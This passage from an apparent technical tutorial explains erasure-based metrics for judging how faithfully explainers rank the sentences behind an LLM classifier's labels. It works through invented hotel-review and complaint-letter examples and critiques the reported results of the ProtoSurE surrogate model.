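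Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, devised this test for attention weights, the numbers inside some networks that set how much each word or sentence contributes to the next stage of the computation. They set the largest weight to zero, then the next largest, and continued until the decision changed. The ideal benchmark would have been the smallest set of weights whose removal could change the decision, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they compared different rankings with one another. If following another ranking changes the decision with fewer removals, the first ranking did not put the decisive items at the top. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted words from the input instead, which makes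 the test usable on a model whose internals are inaccessible.

Some texts never flip, and testers disagree on how to score them. Serrano and Smith left them out, while Zhou and Shah, Chan and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues gave them a score of 1. Suppose 60 of 100 reviews flip after losing 40% of their sentences on average, and the other 40 never flip. The average flip fraction is 0.40 if the tester drops those 40 reviews and 0.64 if the tester scores them as 1.

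Chan and colleagues note that which texts flip also depends on the label the LLM gives to an empty text. If that label is "negative", every positive review must flip by the time all its text is deleted, but a negative review may never flip. An explainer could then seem to explain positive reviews better only because of the LLM's default answer. Reporting the flip fraction separately for each original label would show this difference.

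The *decision flip on the top sentence* is simpler:

top-sentence flip = 1 if removing the top-ranked sentence changes the label, and 0 if it doesn't

The average score over a test set is the share of texts whose label flips, and higher is better. The example scores 0 because deleting s1 doesn't change the label. Chrysostomou and Aletras introduced the metric for single words, and Wei and colleagues adapted it to sentences. It suits an interface that shows users one sentence as the reason for a decision, because it measures how often the LLM would have decided differently without that sentence. But flips are rare. When Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by ordinary attention weights and their gradients, removing the top word changed between 5% and 12% of decisions on average. On all the other texts, a ranking scores 0 no matter how well it orders the words.

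### Does the ranking match the effects?

Comprehensiveness rewards a ranking for putting influential text early, but it never tests the lower-ranked sentences on their own. By the time the tester removes s3, the first two sentences have already gone. *Deletion rank correlation* compares the ranking with the effect of removing each sentence from the otherwise complete text:

deletion rank correlation = ρ(importance scores, falls in confidence when each sentence is removed alone)

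Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put their items in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Higher is better. If there are no ties among n items, and d is the difference between an item's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

| Sentence | Rank in the explanation | Fall in confidence when removed alone | Rank by fall | d² |
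|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, room | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| s2, staff | 2 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| s3, station | 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| s4, breakfast | 4 | −0.02 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The explainer's only error was ranking the staff above the station, which is the smallest error possible with four sentences. However, 4 of the 24 possible orders score 0.8 or more, so a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. A single short review is therefore weak evidence about an explainer, and the score is useful only as an average over many texts.

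The explainer also may not have made an error. Removing s2 alone lowers confidence by 0.05, but removing it after s1 lowers confidence by 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.40. The praise for the staff matters more when the praise for the room isn't there to support the label. Deletion rank correlation uses only the 0.05 drop, and comprehensiveness uses only the confidence after both removals.

The metric goes back to *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), in which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola correlated features' relevance scores with the drops in probability when those features were removed. They used images of digits and tables of numbers, not text. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents as both text and images, includes a version called "faithfulness estimation".

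*Insertion rank correlation* follows confidence as a text grows. The tester starts with the empty review and adds sentences from the least important to the most important:

insertion rank correlation = ρ(confidence after each insertion, number of sentences inserted)

Insertion uses the opposite order from sufficiency. It produces the same texts as comprehensiveness, in reverse, so confidence goes from 0.50 to 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and finally 0.90. From lowest to highest, these values rank 3rd, 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th, whereas a steady rise would rank 1st to 5th in order. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. As with deletion rank correlation, higher is better, and the range is the same.

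Zhou and Shah credit this metric to Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) built a related test into a software toolkit. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, their paper, gives the reasoning behind the metric, which is that adding positive evidence for a class should raise its probability, provided the pieces of evidence are independent.

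In the example, however, the complaint about breakfast goes in first. It is negative evidence, and because the explainer correctly ranked it last, confidence falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Zhou and Shah call this a fundamental flaw. A ranking that separates the evidence for a label from the evidence against it produces a U-shaped curve, and better separation makes the U deeper and the correlation lower. In their experiment, random rankings scored higher on this metric than every explainer they tried. Restricting the test to parts with positive scores doesn't solve the problem, because an explainer could then get a perfect result by giving a positive score to a single part whose removal lowers confidence.

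Insertion rank correlation checks whether each added sentence moves confidence in the expected direction, which an average fall in confidence can't show. But it ignores how far confidence moves. If confidence starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.90 as four sentences are added, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the first three sentences made almost no difference.

All six metrics, as defined here, depend on the order of an explainer's scores, not their size. An explainer that scores s1 ten times as high as s2 does no better or worse than one that scores s1 only slightly higher. Some versions of the two correlations do use the sizes, because they replace Spearman's correlation with Pearson's, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Arya and colleagues use Pearson's, as do Chan and colleagues. In the four-sentence review, scores of 4, 3, 2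 and 1 give a Pearson deletion correlation of 0.85, while scores of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, in the same order, give 0.97. The second set better matches the actual falls, in which s1's is by far the largest.

### When two sentences carry the same evidence

Removing one piece at a time can fail completely on repetitive text. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", any one of the three adjectives is enough for a positive label, so the label stays positive when only one is removed.

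Such redundancy may be common. Serrano and Smith tested networks that assign an attention weight to each sentence, on three sets of reviews and one set of questions sorted by topic. In 84% to 90% of the texts, the label stayed the same both when they zeroed the largest weight and when they zeroed a random one. This surprised them because these networks usually weighed ten sentences or fewer. Part of their explanation is that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it.

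We can see how the metrics handle this by replacing the sentence about friendly staff in the hotel review with "Our room was immaculate." The two sentences about the room now say the same thing. Suppose confidence stays at 0.90 when either one is deleted but drops to 0.40 when both are. Deleting only the mention of the station lowers confidence by 0.03, and deleting only the mention of breakfast raises it by 0.02. The table compares three rankings of the new review, again with invented numbers.

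| | Room, room, station, breakfast | Station, room, room, breakfast | Room, station, room, breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after removing the top 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.87, 0.85, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.35, 0.50 |
| Confidence when keeping the top 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.88, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
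| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Decision flip fraction (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top-sentence flip (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Most people would say that the LLM called this review positive because of the room. The ranking that puts both room sentences first has the best comprehensiveness and the best flip fraction, because those metrics remove sentences cumulatively and so reach a text with no praise for the room. Deletion rank correlation puts the same ranking last. It gives a better score to the ranking that starts with the station sentence, because removing that sentence alone has a small effect, while removing either room sentence alone has none. Insertion rank correlation also puts the room-first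 ranking last, because adding the breakfast sentence and then the station sentence leaves confidence below its starting point for two steps.

Overlooking the second room sentence hardly affects an explainer's sufficiency score but lowers its comprehensiveness from 0.29 to 0.20. The ranking that places the sentence third has a sufficiency of 0.08, as good as the ranking that places it second, because one room sentence is enough to restore the LLM's confidence. Checking whether an explanation lists *all* the evidence for a decision therefore requires comprehensiveness or the flip fraction. Sufficiency is enough for checking whether a short extract would support the label by itself.

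Deletion rank correlation is partly right here, because the hotel's guest could have left out either one of the sentences about the room without changing the LLM's confidence. But a low effect from deleting a single sentence doesn't prove that the LLM ignored it.

Occlusion also misses redundant evidence. It can't do badly on deletion rank correlation, because its scores are the same falls in confidence that the metric compares them with. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion achieves the best possible result on this metric and on the top-item flip, as long as explainer and metric remove the same units in the same way. A perfect score on these two metrics therefore doesn't measure how well occlusion handles redundant evidence.

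One remedy is to remove random groups of sentences. *DocXEval* includes a metric of this kind, "faithfulness correlation". It adds up the importance scores in each random group of features, then correlates these totals with the changes in output from removing each group. Some groups will contain both sentences about the room, so the result will reflect their joint effect.

### How many calls, and what the LLM must return

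Each shortened text requires another call to the LLM. The table gives the number of calls for each metric separately, including the call on the full text.

| Metric | Calls for L sentences | Calls in the first example | Output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | L + 1 | 5 | Probability |
| Sufficiency | L + 1 | 5 | Probability |
| Decision flip fraction | 2 to L + 1 | 3 | Label |
| Top-sentence flip | 2 | 2 | Label |
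| Deletion rank correlation | L + 1 | 5 | Probability |
| Insertion rank correlation | L + 1 | 5 | Probability |

These add up to 25 calls in the example, but many of the texts are identical, so a tester who stores the results needs only 10. Comprehensiveness takes five calls, which also cover insertion rank correlation and both flip metrics. Sufficiency adds three, for the top one, two and three sentences, since the empty and full reviews are already done. Deletion rank correlation adds two, for the review without s2 and the review without s3. Comprehensiveness already covers the review without s1, and sufficiency already covers the review without s4, which is the same text as the top three sentences. In general, the total is (L + 1) + (L − 1) + (L − 2) = 3L − 2.

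The number of calls to the classifier depends much more on whether sentences or words are deleted than on which metric is used. Chan and colleagues counted the calls needed when deleting words and word pieces. On a set of film reviews averaging 193 of these units, each of the two correlations took 193 calls per review and the flip fraction took 79. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency took only five each, because they used the five percentage cuts instead of every step. Computing all six metrics at every step would take 3 × 193 − 2 = 577 calls for an average review, or 577,000 for a test set of a thousand reviews. Deleting whole sentences instead would take 28,000 calls for the same number of reviews, if each had ten sentences.

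Comparing several explainers on the same text takes fewer calls if the tester reuses results. The full review, the empty review and the L single removals are the same for every ranking, so each explainer needs at most 2L − 4 new calls. Testing five explainers on a ten-sentence review therefore takes at most 12 + 5 × 16 = 92 calls, compared with 140 if the tester starts again for each one. A four-sentence review has only 16 possible combinations of sentences, so 16 calls cover every possible ranking.

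None of the six metrics requires access to the LLM's internals, even if the explainer under test does. Four of them require a probability for the original label. The two flip metrics, as Zhou and Shah define them, use only the predicted label, so they are the only ones a tester can compute directly when a service returns only labels.

If the service samples its answers, the tester could estimate the missing probability by sending each text many times and counting the labels. Twenty repetitions would turn the example's 10 calls into 200. An estimate near 0.60 would still have a standard error of about 0.11, which is larger than several of the differences that the metrics depend on. With labels alone, the tester learns only that the review stayed positive without s1 and turned negative after s2 was also deleted. Confidence might have fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 and then to 0.40, or from 0.90 to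 0.89 and then to 0.49, and the flip scores would be the same in both cases.

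## What happens when one explainer is tested both ways?

Wei and colleagues introduced the surrogate model ProtoSurE in *Learning to Explain* (2025). They tested its label agreement and its reasoning fidelity and reported the results separately. The revised conference version, *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026), changed some of the numbers. ProtoSurE's label agreement is high, and on average its rankings score better on the erasure metrics than those of four attribution methods, but some of the erasure scores are only slightly better than chance.

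### How ProtoSurE scores a review

ProtoSurE classifies a text by comparing its sentences with *prototypes*, each of which stands for a recurring idea such as praise for a clean room. It works in four steps.

1. It splits the text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
2. A small pretrained language model, the encoder, turns each token into a list of numbers. ProtoSurE combines these into one list for the whole sentence, called its embedding.
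3. ProtoSurE computes the cosine similarity between the sentence and every prototype. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. A linear classifier multiplies each similarity by a learned weight for each label and adds up the results over all sentences. The label with the highest total is the prediction.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a positive hotel review of three sentences.

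| Sentence | Strongest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Good breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The contributions add up to 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative". Applying softmax to these totals gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−1.57)) = 0.83 in "positive". The contributions also provide the ranking of sentences required to compute the erasure metrics.

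The example shows only the strongest prototype for each sentence, but the real total includes every prototype, and Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000. With thousands of prototypes, many small contributions could outweigh the one shown. A short explanation of this kind therefore summarizes the surrogate, which is itself an approximation of the LLM.

The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences, and training then adjusts them. To make a prototype readable, ProtoSurE displays the training sentence closest to it. The training objective is mainly to predict the LLM's labels. Two smaller terms in the objective keep every prototype near at least one training sentence and the prototypes apart from each other. The objective doesn't include the erasure score, so a good score can't come directly from optimising for it.

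### How much ProtoSurE learns about the LLM's reasons

Apart from the labels, the only information ProtoSurE receives about the LLM is a relevancy map. Wei and colleagues compute the map with an attribution method that traces gradients back through the LLM's attention layers, and use it to give important tokens more weight in the sentence embedding. But they first rescale the scores to add up to 1 within each sentence, so a sentence the LLM relied on heavily has the same total as one it ignored. The map can therefore influence which words represent a sentence, but ProtoSurE has to learn from the labels which sentences mattered more.

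The influence on words is limited too. ProtoSurE adds the rescaled scores to an attention calculation and averages the attention each token receives. The token's weight in the embedding is proportional to exp(a), where a is that average. Since a lies between 0 and 1, no token can have more than e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of another in the same sentence.

Leaving out the relevancy map lowered average label agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the LLM. Wei and colleagues conclude that the map makes the sentence representations more faithful. However, they measured the map's effect only on label agreement, so it's unclear whether it improves the ranking of sentences.

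ProtoSurE also embeds each sentence separately, so a sentence gets nearly the same score whatever surrounds it. For example, "This one was the opposite" is praise if it follows a complaint about another hotel, and a complaint if it follows praise for one, but ProtoSurE can barely distinguish the two cases. In the 2025 version, Wei and colleagues list sentence order and interactions between sentences among the things the method may miss. An LLM processes the whole review at once, so ProtoSurE can't fully reproduce the LLM's reasoning on texts where context changes what a sentence means.

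### Label agreement

The main experiment used four open models with three to eight billion parameters and four datasets. IMDB contains film reviews and Hotel contains hotel reviews, both labelled "positive" or "negative". The DBPedia texts used were descriptions of people, animals, buildings and natural places, drawn from Wikipedia. Consumer Complaints contains complaints about four kinds of financial product. The 2025 version gives ProtoSurE's label agreement for all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

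| Target model | IMDB | Hotel | DBPedia | Consumer Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 98.7% | 87.0% | 84.4% |

Agreement averages 89.6% but varies widely. ProtoSurE's labels differ from Mistral-7B's on about 1.3% of hotel reviews and from Llama-3.2-3B's on 29.8% of DBPedia texts. If Llama-3.2-3B used its four labels equally often, 70.2% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.60. The papers don't report how often each LLM assigned each label, so readers can't calculate the actual kappa or see whether ProtoSurE does worse on a particular label.

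They also don't compare ProtoSurE's label agreement with that of a simpler surrogate. In *ProtoLens*, Wei and Zhu (2025) trained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, on the correct labels of the same four datasets. It classified between 87.7% and 99.3% of the texts correctly. A bag-of-words surrogate trained on the LLM's labels might also have reached high agreement, in which case ProtoSurE's score would owe little to its prototypes.

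Changing the number of prototypes affected the two tests differently. With Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, label agreement peaked at 20 prototypes in the 2025 version. In the 2026 version, the top-sentence flip and the deletion rank correlation for the same LLM and dataset kept improving up to about 1,000. Choosing the number by label agreement alone would have given too few prototypes for the best ranking of sentences. However, a surrogate with 1,000 prototypes is harder to read than one with 20.

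### Erasure scores

The main table of the 2026 version compares ProtoSurE with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT on three of the LLMs, leaving out Mistral-7B. The averages below cover the table's 12 combinations of model and dataset. The last column counts the combinations in which ProtoSurE had the best score.

| Metric | ProtoSurE | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | SHAP | DeepLIFT | ProtoSurE best |
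|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.175 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 12 of 12 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 8 of 12 |
| Decision flip fraction (lower is better) | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.758 | 11 of 12 |
| Top-sentence flip (higher is better) | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 9 of 12 |
| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 6 of 12 |
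| Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.335 | 0.327 | 0.324 | 0.312 | 0.307 | 5 of 12 |

ProtoSurE has the best average on every metric and the best score in 51 of the 72 individual comparisons, but some of its leads are small. Its flip fraction of 0.700 means removing 7.0 sentences from a ten-sentence review before the label changes, compared with 7.2 for Integrated Gradients. Its lead in top-sentence flips is larger but uneven. Nearly three-quarters of the lead over Integrated Gradients comes from Llama-3.2-3B on the two sets of reviews, where removing the top sentence changed about 18% of labels for ProtoSurE and about 4% for Integrated Gradients.

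ProtoSurE does best on comprehensiveness, but its results on deletion rank correlation are much less consistent. Repetition in the texts could produce this pattern. Two sentences that praise the room would match the same prototype and get similar scores, so ProtoSurE would rank them next to each other. In the earlier hotel review with two such sentences, that order helped comprehensiveness and hurt deletion rank correlation. Wei and colleagues don't test whether repetition causes the pattern.

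The papers report no results for random rankings, but a random ranking has an expected deletion rank correlation of 0, so ProtoSurE's average of 0.100 is only a little better than chance. With Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB, ProtoSurE scored −0.035, the lowest of the five methods, even though it predicted 93.5% of that model's labels on the same dataset.

### Were the attribution methods at a disadvantage?

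ProtoSurE scores whole sentences, while the attribution methods' sentence scores were averages of token scores. Averaging lowers the score of a long sentence with one decisive word. Suppose "When we finally got upstairs, our room turned out spotless" has a score of 0.30 for "spotless" and 0 for its other nine words, and both words of "Nice location" score 0.04. Averaging gives the room sentence 0.03 and "Nice location" 0.04, so "Nice location" ranks higher. Adding the scores gives 0.30 and 0.08, so the room sentence ranks higher.

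All four methods could have scored sentences more directly, which for occlusion means deleting one sentence at a time. Zhou and Shah's proof implies that occlusion's deletion rank correlation would then be perfect, apart from ties, instead of the 0.092 in the table. This shows how much the reported score depends on the choice to mask tokens and average, though a perfect score wouldn't make occlusion the better explainer.

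SHAP would probably have gained from scoring sentences as well. A review with 200 tokens has far too many token combinations for SHAP's 1,000 samples to cover, while a review with ten sentences has only 1,024 sentence combinations. The experiment supports the claim that ProtoSurE ranks sentences better than averaged token scores do, but it doesn't show that a surrogate ranks them better than an attribution method applied to sentences.

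The comparison also omits the relevancy map that ProtoSurE uses. If the map's scores, summed within each sentence without the rescaling, ranked the sentences as well as ProtoSurE does, the surrogate would add readable prototypes but no reasoning fidelity.

### Sample size and inconsistent figures

Neither version gives error bars for these scores, and the test sets may have been small. A top-sentence flip rate is a number of texts divided by the size of the test set. For DBPedia and Consumer Complaints with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 15 of the 16 rates for the attribution methods equal a whole number divided by 99, to three decimal places. Only about one in ten three-decimal numbers would do so by chance. If these tests did use 99 texts, a rate of 9% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and many of the differences between methods amount to one or two texts.

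Some published averages don't match the results they summarise. The main table of the 2026 version gives ProtoSurE's average comprehensiveness as 0.192, but its 12 scores average 0.175, the figure used above. The table gives its average label agreement as 87.4%, but the 12 figures average 89.0%. The attribution methods' comprehensiveness averages are correct. ProtoSurE still leads on comprehensiveness after the correction, but its lead over Integrated Gradients falls from 0.054 to 0.037.

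Individual scores also changed between versions. ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness with Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia fell from 0.271 in the 2025 version to 0.191 in the 2026 version. The other methods' scores in that comparison stayed the same, so ProtoSurE's lead over Integrated Gradients shrank from 0.083 to 0.003. In the 2026 version, ProtoSurE's label agreement with the same LLM on Consumer Complaints is 83.2% in the main table but 86.2% in the relevancy map experiment. This 3-point difference is five times the improvement credited to the map on that dataset.

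Leaving out Mistral-7B matters more, because in the 2025 version this one model accounted for over half of ProtoSurE's total lead over Integrated Gradients in comprehensiveness. On sufficiency, however, Integrated Gradients beat ProtoSurE with Mistral-7B on all four datasets. ProtoSurE's lead in comprehensiveness seems reliable, since it came first in every combination in both versions, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

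### A test on a closed model

Wei and colleagues also tested ProtoSurE on hotel reviews labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Users can't see this model's internals, so Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the relevancy map can't be used. Wei and colleagues don't explain in the main text what replaced the map. They added SELF-EXP to the comparison, a method that prompts the LLM for the importance scores. They had left it out of the main experiment because the open models often gave incomplete scores or didn't follow the required format.

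| Metric | ProtoSurE | SELF-EXP | Occlusion | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.005 | 0.004 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| Decision flip fraction (lower is better) | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.758 |
| Top-sentence flip (higher is better) | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.163 | 0.188 |
| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | −0.239 | −0.289 | −0.368 | −0.307 |
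| Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.102 |

ProtoSurE ranks first on all six metrics, and Wei and colleagues conclude that its advantage extends to closed models. But a comprehensiveness of 0.005 means deleting the supposedly important sentences lowered confidence by only half a percentage point on average. The deletion rank correlations are all negative, so every method, including ProtoSurE, did worse than expected from a random order.

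The confidence scores may be the problem. ProtoSurE's flip fraction of 0.749 means that the label changed, on average, when about a quarter of the sentences remained. If GPT-4o-mini had started with a confidence of 0.99 and kept the new label once it switched, its confidence in the original label would have been at least 0.49 lower for roughly the last quarter of the deletions. That would give a comprehensiveness of about 0.1, around 20 times the reported value. Either GPT-4o-mini was much less certain than LLM classifiers usually are, its labels often switched back, or the recorded confidence measured something else. Until this is resolved, the two flip metrics are the safer evidence from this test because they need only labels. ProtoSurE leads SHAP by about 1 percentage point on each.

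### Explanations for the texts where the labels differ

ProtoSurE agrees with the LLM on 89.6% of texts on average, so it predicts a different label for about one text in ten. If the LLM had called the three-sentence hotel review "negative", ProtoSurE would still have scored it 2.02 to 0.45 for "positive" and listed three good reasons for a label the LLM didn't give. A user could look at the contributions to "negative" instead, but these were too weak for even ProtoSurE to predict that label.

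Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers such errors a reason not to rely on surrogates. Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the original exactly would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the original model.

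When someone asks for an explanation, the LLM has already produced its label, so the software can simply compare it with ProtoSurE's and withhold the explanation if they differ. This would prevent visibly mistaken explanations, but would leave 1.6% of the hotel reviews Llama-3.1-8B classified without one. Matching labels don't guarantee correct reasons, so separate erasure scores for the texts where the labels match and those where they differ would help. Wei and colleagues report only combined scores.

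The argument that explanations must be wrong is also weaker than it seems. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and that scientists routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions in a theory or model. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they didn't attract one another, yet it explains a great deal about pressure and temperature. This seems a good answer to the demand for perfection. But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, and users of a surrogate need similar knowledge. They can't tell from an average of 89.6% which texts to be careful with.

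Rudin would instead replace the black box with a model that people can read directly, at least for high-stakes decisions. Rudin denies that this must reduce accuracy, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. *ProtoLens* provides some support for this view on text, which is less structured. Wei and Zhu, two of ProtoSurE's three designers, cite Rudin in favour of interpretable models and built a prototype-based classifier that learns from correct labels. It was more accurate than Llama-3-8B, used without training examples, on all four datasets in the ProtoSurE experiments. On hotel reviews it scored 96.3%, against 78.7% for the LLM. The bag-of-words classifier was also more accurate than the LLM on all four.

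Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and a current LLM would be harder to beat. The alternative also requires correct labels, which people often use an LLM to avoid collecting, and an outside auditor can't replace a company's chosen model. The case for ProtoSurE is strongest in these situations. It needs only texts and the LLM's answers to learn the labels, and with just 128 training examples it matched Llama-3.1-8B on 96.5% of hotel reviews. But the 2025 version advises care in high-stakes uses such as healthcare and legal decisions, because a surrogate that fails to match the LLM can mislead.

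Rudin's other objection applies even when every label matches, because a surrogate can reach the same predictions from different features. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin describes, so a surrogate could predict the model's answers fairly accurately from race, which the model never uses. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

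ProtoSurE's label agreement can't rule this out. Wei and colleagues built it with five encoders, and average agreement stayed between 88.8% and 89.5%. They treat this narrow range as a sign of robustness, but because the encoders represent sentences differently, the resulting surrogates may rely on different features of the text while matching the LLM almost equally often. Erasure scores might have distinguished the five surrogates, but the papers report only their label agreement. LLMs can also differ in this way. Chlenski and colleagues found that eleven LLMs agreed more closely on answers than on which sentences had influenced those answers.

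## Can an explainer match the LLM's answers for the wrong reasons?

A surrogate can predict an LLM's labels from a feature the LLM ignores if that feature usually appears in the same texts as the one the LLM uses. Label agreement will then be high even though the explanations are wrong.

Suppose a bank has an LLM sort complaint letters into "debt collection" and "other". The LLM answers "debt collection" when a sentence names a debt collector. A surrogate trained on the LLM's labels instead answers "debt collection" when a sentence has a threatening tone. In 95 of 100 letters, the name and the tone are either both present or both absent.

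| Number of letters | Names a collector | Threatening tone | LLM's label | Surrogate's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Yes | Yes | Debt collection | Debt collection |
| 47 | No | No | Other | Other |
| 3 | Yes | No | Debt collection | Other |
| 2 | No | Yes | Other | Debt collection |

The explainer's labels match the LLM's on 95% of the letters. Agreement is also high within each class, at 94% for the letters that the LLM labels "debt collection" and 96% for the rest, so checking the classes separately doesn't reveal a problem. Cohen's kappa is 0.90.

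One of the 48 letters with both features reads:

1. Harlow Recovery has written to me four times.
2. The last letter said I would regret it if I didn't pay.
3. I have never had this account.
4. Please correct my file.

The surrogate ranks sentence 2 first and gives the other three a score of zero. Deleting sentence 2 leaves the collector's name in place, and the LLM's answer stays the same. The surrogate therefore scores 0 for the top-sentence flip on all 48 letters, while a ranking that put the collector's name first would score 1. Suppose the LLM's confidence is 0.95 with the name and 0.05 without it. Comprehensiveness would be 0.72 for the ranking that puts the name first. The surrogate would average 0.36, worse than the 0.45 average for a random order, because the name comes second, third or fourth depending on how the tester breaks the tie.

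Deletion exposes the error because it produces a letter that names a collector but contains no threat, and only 3 of the original 100 letters are like that. A tester could also expose it by collecting more letters with just one of the two features, since the surrogate would mislabel all of them. But the tester would first have to suspect that the name and the tone needed to be separated, whereas an erasure test requires only the surrogate's ranking.

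The 47 letters with neither feature can't help test the explanation. Deleting text can't add a collector's name, so the LLM will keep answering "other", and even a correct explanation will score 0 for the flip.

### Perfect agreement from a different feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even 100% agreement can't rule out this kind of error. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The target outputs 1 if x₂ is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 if x₁ is at least zero, so they agree on every input in the data even though the surrogate never uses x₂. A second theorem covers less extreme cases, in which a readable model can reconstruct the omitted feature fairly accurately from the others.

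They also tested whether such surrogates would mislead people. They built a classifier that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The classifier was a short set of rules, so they knew which features it used. They built a surrogate that left out race and gender and instead cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates, neither of which the classifier used. The surrogate agreed with the classifier on 98.2% of test cases.

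Law students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three surrogates, and said whether they trusted the classifier enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the rules did, compared with 88% of those who saw the surrogate without race and gender. Another surrogate, which did mention race and gender, had 98.9% agreement with the classifier, but only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the classifier enough to deploy it. These percentages are rough because the 41 students were split into four groups, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

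A surrogate can also lead people to think that the target uses a feature it doesn't, as in the earlier reoffending example. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race directly.

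### When the features come apart

If an explainer matches a model's answers by relying on a correlated feature, their agreement should fall when the correlation changes. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Good Teachers Explain* by training small "student" image classifiers to imitate the output of a larger "teacher" that distinguished land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, the background almost always indicated the kind of bird, but the teacher had already learned to rely on the bird itself. On test photographs with the backgrounds swapped, four kinds of student agreed with the teacher only 55% to 59% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

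Even those figures probably make the students look better than they were. On this two-label task, a teacher that was always right would have agreed with each student only as often as the student was right, between 20% and 28% of the time. The teacher must therefore have made many of the same mistakes.

Training the students to match both the teacher's heat maps and its output raised agreement on the swapped photographs to between 64% and 69%. Wei and colleagues had a similar aim when they gave ProtoSurE a map of the tokens that mattered to the LLM. But longer training on more varied images also helped in the bird experiment, so matching the output alone may suffice if the training data separate the features often enough.

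### The right ranking with the wrong labels

An explainer can also give different answers from the LLM even though it has learned how the LLM weighs the evidence. Suppose the LLM weighs several kinds of evidence in a complaint letter. Each sentence adds to or subtracts from a total, and the LLM's log-odds for "debt collection" are that total minus 1. A surrogate has learned the correct score for every sentence but subtracts 3 instead of 1.

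In one letter, the sentence that names the collector scores 2.0, a threat scores 0.5, a disputed amount scores 0.3 and a compliment to the bank scores −0.2. The total is 2.6, so the LLM's log-odds are 1.6 and it answers "debt collection" with a confidence of 0.83. The surrogate's log-odds are −0.4, so it answers "other".

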